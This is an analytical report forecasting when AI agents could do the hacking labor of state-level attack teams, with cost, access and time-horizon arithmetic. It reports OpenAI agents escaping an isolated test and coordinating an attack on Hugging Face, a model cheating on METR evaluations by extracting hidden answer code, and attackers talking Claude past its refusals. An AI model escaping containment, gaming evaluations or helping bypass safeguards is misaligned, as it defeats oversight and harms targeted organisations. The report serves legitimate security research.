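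Other limits affect the result in both directions. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. Each open model still matched the same closed one when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks in its suite.

If the best closed model's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, open models that lag it by four to seven months have 36% to 55% of its horizon (own arithmetic). This assumes steady growth, and AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. With the same lag, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

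Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the best closed models. It finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On a test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading closed models averaged 20. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* predicted that Kimi K3 would cost much more than other open models, so the strongest open model may not be the cheapest.

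### Four ways to get the labor

AISI measures its lag from a closed model's release, but the developer has the capability before then. The access delay therefore depends on how an attacker gets the model.

| Route | When it opens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's internal model | As soon as the capability exists | The developer's own security, or the law |
| Restricted release | When the developer admits selected customers | Vetting, and governments that can withdraw access |
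| Misuse of a public service | On the day of public release | Safeguards, monitoring and account bans |
| Open weights | Four to seven months after a comparable closed model, by AISI's measure | Hardware, and weaker models |

An AI company's internal models are available earliest but are the hardest for attackers to access. An insider could misuse one, a thief could steal its weights, and a government might obtain it from a company under its jurisdiction. Such models can also reach outside systems without an attacker's help. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke out of what the company believed was an isolated test in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's production systems. They blame the weak isolation and the decision to disable safeguards, and reject the claim that the models had "gone rogue".

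For theft, the access delay depends partly on the developer's choice of security level, which the forecast is supposed to inform. If a company at SL3 trains a model that can do an OC4 team's work, an OC4 agency may be able to steal it within weeks. Better security lengthens the delay for that agency and for anyone it shares the weights with.

Governments can suddenly cut off access to a restricted release. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licenses before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A directive like this can delay attackers, but it also takes the models away from defenders.

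Providers monitor public AI services for misuse, but attackers can still get past it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone attacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The two services flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren's explanation is that criminal hacking and legitimate security testing look alike unless the provider knows who the user is and what they intend.

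Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor how copies are used, recall them, ban their users or repair their safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests in AISI's tests, but its refusals did not hold up for long.

### Different dates for different attackers

If a developer has a new capability for three months before releasing it to the public, and an open-weight model matches it four to seven months after the release, the routes open at the times below. Apart from the lags, the figures are this report's own arithmetic.

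| Attacker | Likely route | Months after the capability first exists |
|---|---|---|
| State that hosts the developer | Internal model or early access | 0 to 3 |
| Another capable state | Stolen weights | 0 or more, depending on the developer's security |
| Criminal group | Public service | 3 |
| Criminal group | Open weights on rented servers | 7 to 10 |
| Amateur | Public service | 3 |
| Amateur | A model on a home computer | Up to 15 |

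The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. The finding is not specific to hacking. Small models may do worse on long attacks than on benchmarks, since Epoch AI also warns that models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle.

The amateur and the gang get the public service on the same day, but the gang gets more work from it. Once the provider bans their accounts, the gang can run a large open-weight model on rented servers, while the amateur may have only a home computer. The gang also has members who can tell when the model is wrong. Uren judges that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but cannot yet run a whole campaign on request.

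The delays from price and access overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them together. If a capability first costs $50 per expert-hour and its price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it reaches a gang's $5 threshold after 12 to 17 months. By then, an open-weight version would have been available for several months, so the gang's wait depends on price. If the capability costs $5 from the start, the gang has to wait only for access. Open-weight releases can also lower the price, as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did for the tasks they could solve.

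### How many copies an attacker can run

An attacker's budget limits the number of AI copies sooner than the world's chip supply does, at least when the attacker pays for a service. At 15.4 hours per run, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 per hour of running time on the hardened range, or $96,000 for a year of continuous running. A gang's $1 million would run about ten copies for a year, an OC2 hacker's $10,000 would run one copy for 38 days, and an amateur's $1,000 would run one for less than four days (own arithmetic).

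Attackers who want to avoid a provider's monitoring need hardware to run the model themselves. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, the set would cost $540,000, more than half of an OC3 budget, before the gang had paid for electricity or anything else in the operation (own arithmetic). Renting is cheaper for a few months' work, but the gang would again depend on a supplier who can cut it off. The same chips can serve several copies of the model at once.

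A state would be limited more in how many operations it could run than in whether it could run any one of them. An OC4 operation would need 230 AI copies if nine-tenths of their work were wasted, so a hundred such operations a year would need 23,000. If each copy occupied one $30,000 chip, the chips would cost $690 million, compared with $1 billion for the combined budgets of the hundred operations. These totals are this report's own arithmetic, and one chip per copy is a guess. A leading cyber power could afford that, but the operations would compete with its AI companies for chips.

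Most states have much less computing power. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and China's share is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Any other state that wanted thousands of AI copies would probably have to rent them abroad, and a provider or foreign government could refuse.

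Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so an attacker with a constant share of that capacity could run 4.6 times as many copies of the same model. But demand for chips still exceeds supply, which may be one reason the price of a given level of AI capability stopped falling in early 2026.

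## What AI labor cannot replace in a state-level operation

A gang that can pay for half the labor of a large OC4 operation still lacks most of the other advantages of attackers in RAND's upper tiers, such as secret knowledge, long-standing access, legal cover, and people who recruit informants or carry out physical operations. Some of these advantages come from past labor, which AI could reproduce, but others depend on law, physical presence, or the passage of time.

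### Inputs other than labor

Undisclosed knowledge is probably the easiest of these inputs for AI labor to replace. Much of it consists of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. A 2017 RAND study found that outsiders take a median of five years to detect a flaw that an exploit developer has found, so an agency that keeps searching can build a stock. RAND considers an attacker with 50 zero-days a different kind of threat from an attacker with two, because the larger stock can overcome modest layered defenses and monitoring software. Zero-days sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million each, and an OC3 group's whole budget would not buy one at the top price.

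Skilled people found those flaws, however, and AI can now find them too. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos Preview identified thousands of serious zero-days and developed working exploits 72.4% of the time in testing. An attacker with a comparable model might build a useful stock of zero-days without decades of work. But defenders can search the same code with the same models, so new finds would probably stay secret for less time. States' existing stocks would lose value for the same reason.

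Secret research methods are harder to reproduce. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a cipher-breaking technique that became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it. A model trained only on public sources would have to rediscover a secret technique like this, which is much harder than finding another flaw in a web browser.

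Access that took decades to build is even harder for AI labor to replace, because most of that time was spent waiting. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. The export version of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, contained a backdoor from 1995 that became public only in 2023. Anyone who wants similar access has to wait for customers to buy and install the equipment, and running more copies of a model does not shorten that wait. Ordinary attack infrastructure, such as rented servers, is much easier to replace, and OC3 groups already have plenty of it.

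Legal cover and the power to intercept come from being a government. RAND warns that its analysis understates the difficulty AI companies face in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A gang cannot get that power by adding staff, human or artificial. It may need less legal cover if investigators cannot identify it, and CSIS argues that AI makes identification harder by making attackers' code look alike and removing linguistic clues. Anonymity is only a partial substitute for legal cover, since a gang may still expose itself when it collects its money.

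AI labor has already reduced the number of people needed to place an insider, although insiders and physical operations still seem to require people. CSIS describes a North Korean group, Jasper Sleet, whose operatives get remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. They use AI to create fake personas, disguise themselves in video interviews and keep up with three or four jobs at once. RAND counts placing job candidates as a human-intelligence method, so AI already helps with at least one method of this kind. A job that requires someone to come to the office would be much harder to get this way.

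### Which attack methods depend on labor

RAND's 38 attack methods give a rough idea of how much an attacker could do with labor alone. The table sorts them by the input that seems scarcest for each. The nine categories are RAND's, but the sorting is this report's own, based on RAND's descriptions.

| RAND's category | Mainly skilled labor | Mainly access or influence | Mainly physical presence or human sources |
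|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 0 | 5 |
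| Total | 18 | 8 | 12 |

Several of these placements are debatable. Breaking encryption is in the labor column, but RAND expects only a few states to be able to break foundational schemes. Bulk access to zero-days is in the access column because RAND describes states obtaining it through disclosure laws or secret channels, but it would move to the labor column if AI could find enough flaws. In the supply chain category, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through open-source software scored highly at every tier, while compromising hardware takes physical access, manufacturing relationships or a sustained presence.

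RAND notes that different kinds of attack can often serve as independent paths to the weights, so the totals don't mean that AI labor can do 18/38 of an operation. A company that has closed 37 of the 38 paths may still lose its weights through the last one. If it has closed all 18 labor-intensive paths, it could be fairly safe from an attacker who has only labor.

RAND's feasibility scores can't show how much additional labor would help an attacker. Each score estimates how likely a single operation from a given tier is to succeed with a method and get closer to the weights of an average technology company at SL1. It combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. AI labor mostly affects the attacker's ability to exploit the weakness. For the eight methods that RAND considered out of a gang's reach, the score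 alone doesn't show whether the gang lacks the skill, the access or the willingness to take the risk.

The scores are also least certain for the attacks and tiers that matter most to a forecast. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and interception. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers.

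Skilled labor was never the main barrier to stealing research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five tiers. They also judged that even amateurs could use several other routes, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees. A valuable technique can leak in a short conversation, whereas stealing model weights can mean copying terabytes of data. The date when AI labor matches an OC4 team is therefore more informative about the security of weights than about that of research secrets.

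A thief also needs the means to use a stolen secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone who has enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it, or who can sell it to someone who does. AI labor might supply the engineering, but not the computing power.

### Tests on simulated targets

AISI's cyber ranges are closer to whole operations than its short tasks are. Mythos Preview finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, and GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. According to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

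Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better in about 18% of such comparisons. The 95% interval for its success rate on "Cooling Tower" is 7% to 65% (own arithmetic). Still, solving a range that no earlier model had solved is meaningful evidence of progress.

Both ranges give the model its initial access, so they don't test the break-in. They are also undefended, so they can't show whether a model would avoid detection, recover after defenders removed it from a machine, or keep its access for months. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups it considers, such as state actors, keep their access for years before anyone discovers them.

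Even slightly attentive defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 2% chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker would complete all of them unnoticed about 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to 19%, and at 10% to about 3%. A model that finishes 60% of undefended attempts would succeed unnoticed in about 31%, 12% or 2% of attempts at these three risk levels. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that the risks are independent and that any exposure ends the attack.

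GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved AISI's hardened range, so the objection that models can beat only poorly defended targets is weaker than it was in the spring of 2026. But models barely improved at evading detection in Irregular's tests, so closely watched networks may still be much harder targets.

RAND gave novices and more technical users chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots brought no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. A later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for a total of less than $20. They needed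 no expert prompting, but a person had to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

The results differ sharply, but the models in the later study were newer and could act for themselves instead of advising a person who had to carry out the advice. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers also ran the agents themselves, so they inferred their conclusion about novices from how little skill the prompts required. That inference is reasonable because the main remaining obstacle was installing the software.

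One agent built on progress that a different model had made in an earlier attack on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired. The earlier progress also made at least one run easier than starting from scratch.

These results are good evidence that AI labor can make up for missing skill at the bottom of RAND's scale. They provide little evidence about OC4, because the targets were passive and the challenges didn't require insiders, physical access or long-term secrecy. They also don't provide a labor equivalent for the harder challenges, because participants rarely solved them and there is no human time to compare against. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations will probably need active defenders, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

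### A risk model of OC3 and OC4 attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates what AI adds to attackers' results instead of how many people it replaces. It covers nine types of attack and calculates the yearly harm from each:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modelers first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI with given scores on the Cybench and BountyBench tests. Simulations combined the answers into a range of possible harm.

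This model multiplies the four factors, so small improvements compound. If AI raised each factor by half, expected harm would increase about fivefold (own arithmetic), even if no gang moved up a tier. The modelers found that all four factors contributed to the increase in harm across the scenarios and that none was the main cause.

The model also shows how an input that AI cannot supply limits an attack's overall chance of success. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. Suppose four digital stages each succeed half the time, and a fifth stage, which needs an insider, succeeds 10% of the time. The attack then works in about 0.6% of attempts. If AI raises each digital stage to 90%, the attack works in about 6.6% of attempts, roughly ten times as many. Even if the digital stages always succeeded, the attack would work in only 10% of attempts (own arithmetic).

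Two of the nine scenarios, OC3 ransomware and an OC4 attack to disrupt infrastructure, are the model's examples of "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. For an AI company that relies on being too hard a target for gangs, this is the most important effect.

The model estimates that the AI of 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Its estimates are higher still for AI that can reliably do every task in both tests. They show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more. Among the 14 stages of an attack, AI helps most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. AISI's ranges give the AI its initial access, so they may leave out a stage where AI is especially useful.

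These estimates are educated guesses. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, so at least one of the two target-uplift scenarios relies on language models simulating experts. The simulated experts roughly agreed with the human ones about probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers. The human experts disagreed more as the test tasks became harder, so the estimates for the most capable AI are the least certain. Those estimates are now the relevant ones because Mythos Preview has since scored 100% on Cybench.

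The modelers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model's structure is more useful than its results, because a forecaster can use it to specify which stages AI improves and which it does not affect.

### How real operations used AI labor

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) disclosed a campaign in which AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

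AI's large share of the work is strong evidence that it can take over much of the routine labor in a real campaign, but weaker evidence that it can move an attacker up a tier. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which presumably had legal cover and other state resources from the start. The group also spread its effort over about 30 targets, whereas RAND's OC4 describes a single operation.

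A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence about small attackers than about states. CSIS describes one capable operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and refine exploits faster. Claude Code at first refused to do reconnaissance, but the operator got around its safeguards and was running live attacks within 40 minutes. By headcount, this was an OC1 or OC2 operation, but it did work that would normally suggest a team. The operator still directed every stage, so the case supports the view that AI multiplies skilled labor more than the view that AI replaces it.

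In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human directing them. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can coordinate in the numbers a higher-tier operation needs. If 700 agents had worked without a break for the three days from July 11 to 13, they would have run for about 50,000 hours, a quarter of the labor total for the largest OC4 operation (own arithmetic). Those would be hours of running time, not expert-hours, and many agents may have repeated each other's work. But coordination, which IAPS listed as an obstacle to autonomous operations, now looks like a much less serious problem, at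 least for attacks lasting a few days.

In other respects, the breach was unlike a state operation. OpenAI had unintentionally supplied the models, computing power and reduced safeguards, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, which did not require a plan lasting months. The attack also did not stay secret for long, which an intelligence agency seeking lasting access would count as a failure. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

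The breach therefore doesn't fit any single tier. The number of workers was between the headcounts of OC4 and OC5, the duration was closest to OC1's, and the agents had no human sources or state access. But they got into a real company's production systems, so an operation can evidently do serious damage without everything on RAND's list for OC4.

### Does the scarcest input set the pace?

One view is that cheaper labor soon stops helping, because the attacker is still limited by whatever remains scarce. Suppose an operation needs nine months of digital work and then three months to recruit an insider. AI that does the digital work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to just under four. AI that does it a hundred times faster saves less than one more month, and no speedup of the digital work can bring the total below three (own arithmetic). Sulmeyer's point about unpredictable effects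 is another version of this argument.

CSIS concludes that AI has so far made attacks faster and cheaper without changing what kinds of attack are possible. It cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, but notes that most of these attacks used existing methods. When Russian hackers put an AI model inside a piece of malware, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness. CSIS's conclusion is fair for 2025, but the article predates the Hugging Face breach and may understate what agents can do without direction.

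The opposing view is that an attacker with abundant labor can look for a route that avoids the scarce input. Instead of recruiting an insider, it can examine every supplier, forgotten server and old account until it finds a way in. If ten routes each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 65%, but it would be only 10% if all ten depended on the same weakness (own arithmetic). Extra labor is therefore more valuable when the remaining routes don't share the same weaknesses.

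Attackers who can get in with a working login don't need a state's stock of secret flaws, and real intrusions suggest that they often can. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and weaknesses in identity systems, such as stolen or leaked logins, played a material role in almost 90% of the cases Palo Alto Networks investigated. These figures come from detected attacks on mostly ordinary organizations, so they probably overstate how often a working login would be enough against a company that guards its model weights carefully.

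Even very secure networks are less isolated than they were designed to be. One expert told RAND that Secret and Top Secret networks that are supposed to have no internet connection had about 300 unintended communication events a year. A patient attacker could benefit from such mistakes. But RAND also cites a review of 17 malware frameworks for reaching isolated networks, and investigators suspected that states had used all 17. This suggests that isolation has kept out most attackers without state resources, although some may have gotten in without being caught.

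The evidence favors the abundant-labor view for targets with many digital routes still open, which probably include many companies at SL3 or below. The Hugging Face and Mexican breaches both succeeded without any known insider or physical operation. The scarcest-input view is more plausible for a target that has isolated its weights and closed most digital routes, but there is much less evidence about such targets because none of the tests or breaches described here involved one.

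Attackers also differ in whether labor is their scarcest input. A medium-sized state may already have intelligence officers, legal cover and control over its own telephone networks, but too few skilled hackers to run many OC4 operations. AI labor could supply the main thing that state lacks. A criminal gang with the same AI would still lack diplomats, the power to intercept communications and protection from arrest.

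According to CSIS, CrowdStrike considers moderately resourced groups "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI. Its examples include the ransomware group Akira and North Korea. CSIS attributes this to such groups knowing enough to check an AI's work but previously lacking the resources to operate at scale. However, the December 2025 risk model showed no consistent advantage for attackers at any particular level, so this judgment is plausible but not established.

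When AI labor matches an OC4 team, the effect will therefore depend on what else the attacker has. A gang will be able to run much stronger OC3 operations, while a state that lacked only hackers may become able to run full OC4 operations almost at once. The inputs that AI labor cannot replace are unlikely to give much extra time to a company that mainly fears such states.

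## Which assumptions move the date most

A simple baseline forecast starts with the 3.1-hour hacking horizon that Lyptus measured for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. The target is one working month, or 192 hours, at 50% reliability, as in the projection that gave late 2028 to mid-2030. The horizon must double almost six times to reach it. At Lyptus's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that would take 34 months, until December 2028.

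The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values. It is this report's own illustration.

| Changed assumption | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | December 2028 | – |
| Start at 10.5 hours (ten million tokens per attempt) | February 2028 | 10 months earlier |
| Doubling time of 4.7 months | June 2028 | 6 months earlier |
| Doubling time of 9.8 months | December 2030 | 24 months later |
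| Target of 40 hours | November 2027 | 13 months earlier |
| Target of 2,000 hours | July 2030 | 19 months later |
| 80% reliability | April 2030 | 16 months later |
| Attacker waits for open weights | April to July 2029 | 4 to 7 months later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | 7 months earlier |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | October 2029 | 10 months later |

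The target and the doubling time have the largest effects. Raising the target from 40 hours to 2,000, a fiftyfold increase, moves the date by 32 months. Going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest moves it by 30 months, but the slowest, 9.8 months, is Lyptus's average since 2019, and every fit that starts in 2024 gives between four and six months. Within that narrower range, the date moves only from February 2028 to February 2029, so the target is the largest source of uncertainty.

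The reliability row assumes that the 50% horizon for hacking is roughly seven times the 80% horizon, as METR measured for GPT-5.2 on software tasks. METR found a four- to sixfold gap for earlier models, which would add 11 to 15 months instead of 16 (own arithmetic). The open-weights row uses AISI's estimate of the lag. Lyptus's estimate, 5.7 months according to The Decoder, is in the middle of AISI's range.

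### Starting from newer measurements

The newest usable measurement of hacking is AISI's lower bound of eight hours, from April 2026. Starting from that measurement moves the baseline date six months earlier, to June 2028. Because eight hours is a lower bound, June 2028 is the latest date if the other assumptions hold. With AISI's own doubling time of 4.7 months, the date is early 2028.

METR published a newer measurement for software on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so a forecaster should check them against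 METR's own before relying on them.

A forecaster who uses the software figure for hacking has to guess how far hacking lags behind software. GPT-5.2's software horizon was about twice the hacking horizon Lyptus measured for GPT-5.3 Codex two months later. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its hacking horizon was about 20 hours at its launch in September 2026. The tenfold gap from mid-2025 would imply a hacking horizon of only four hours, which AISI's April results contradict.

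| Starting measurement | Horizon | 192 hours, at 5.7 months per doubling | 192 hours, at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| AISI, April 2026 | At least 8 hours | June 2028 or earlier | Early 2028 or earlier |
| METR's software horizon, September 2026, halved | About 20 hours | March 2028 | December 2027 |

The dates in this table are this report's own calculations. If the hacking horizon is a quarter of the software horizon instead of half, the date in the last row moves one doubling later, to September 2028 at the baseline pace. The updated baseline is around the first half of 2028, six to nine months earlier than the original.

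The older data gave a much later date. In June 2025, Peters found a six-minute horizon and a five-month doubling time, which would put the 192-hour horizon around the end of 2029 (own arithmetic). Some of the difference comes from his method rather than from progress.

### What more testing could settle

The starting point is uncertain mostly because the tests are too easy, so harder tests would help. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview, which is at least 16 hours on software tasks, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at the baseline pace (this report's calculation).

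Cheating also makes models hard to measure, and longer tasks alone won't fix that. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes overstates how well the model does the intended work, but counting them all as failures could understate what a hacker could do with it, since much of a hacker's job is exploiting unintended weaknesses.

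Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's software results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

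If hacking tasks behave the same way, Lyptus's recent doubling time may overstate future growth. Its trend implies a horizon of eight or nine minutes at the start of 2024 (own arithmetic), so the early part of the growth was in the easy region. But the April 2026 jump happened well above that region, which is some evidence against such a slowdown.

More data would also show how far the 80% hacking horizon lags behind the 50% one, but not which reliability to require, because that depends on how many failures an attacker can tolerate. Similarly, experiments that divide a long operation among many AI copies could narrow the target length's range of 40 to 2,000 hours, but someone would still have to decide what counts as doing a tier's work.

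Whether AI must match a tier's staff or its whole capability is purely a matter of definition. A forecaster who requires everything an OC4 operation has, including informants and legal cover, may never get a crossing date for a criminal gang. At the other extreme, models may already meet one published threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which a model can reach either by finding and developing working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet this threshold, which is not defined by headcount or months of work.

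### Steady, faster or slower growth

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would produce steady exponential growth. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and one mistake ruins it. The longest task the model completes half the time is then

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

An error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and 0.5% allows about 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Errors typically fall as a power of the computing power used in training. If computing power grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially.

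By the same mechanism, horizons would grow more slowly if companies could no longer expand their computing power as fast. Halving the growth rate of computing power would double the horizon's doubling time. If that happened in January 2028, the baseline date would slip 11 months to November 2029 (this report's calculation, ignoring improvements in training methods). The link between horizons and computing power is tentative because researchers inferred some of the horizons used to establish it from scores on other benchmarks.

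*Think Fast* (2026) also supports steady growth. It found that an exponential fitted its horizons more naturally than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which the doublings shorten so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. In the table's row with doublings that shorten by 10%, the horizon would also become infinite, in November 2030 (own arithmetic). But *Think Fast* measured models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Their horizons double every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of task, so they are a doubtful guide to agents that reason for hours.

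In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that the newest models were on trend. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, he cites a 2025 forecast of 87% on a software engineering benchmark by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at that time, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. This is weak evidence about pace, because scores capped at 100% can't show whether horizons have started to grow faster. Meserole himself says many public hacking benchmarks are close to saturated.

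The main evidence for acceleration comes from a METR investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

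If hacking horizons had also grown twice as fast since February 2026, the baseline date would be July 2027, 17 months earlier. At the ends of METR's interval, it would be April 2028 or January 2027 (own arithmetic). Public models show a smaller change. METR's software horizon now reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, 11% faster than the earlier rate of about every four months. thezvi acknowledges that, judging by public models alone, Mythos Preview could have been a single step up on an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

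AISI's hacking results also point to faster growth. AISI kept raising its forecasts through 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the pace by saying that the technology now helps to improve itself. The missed forecasts are weaker evidence of faster growth than they seem, because the forecasts may have been too cautious.

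Results on Irregular's long attack scenarios suggest an even faster pace. They imply that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about two doublings longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet METR's report on Sol and the launch of Astra were only about ten weeks apart. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would grow by about half a doubling in ten weeks (own arithmetic). But the difference between two models from one company can easily be unusually large.

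Naam takes the opposing view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI can finish are far shorter than benchmark trends predict. The length of tasks that AI could finish at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. He attributes this to a selection effect, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can grade.

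METR's update lends Naam some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve models by training them on tasks with automatic checks, which is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm.

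Much of hacking is easy to check, because an exploit either works or doesn't, so I expect the digital labor of an operation to follow the benchmark trend more closely than research does. Deciding whether to abandon a plan and working out whether a defender has noticed something are more like the judgment tasks that models still do badly. A forecast for replacing the whole operation's staff should therefore give a later and less certain date than one for replacing only its exploit developers.

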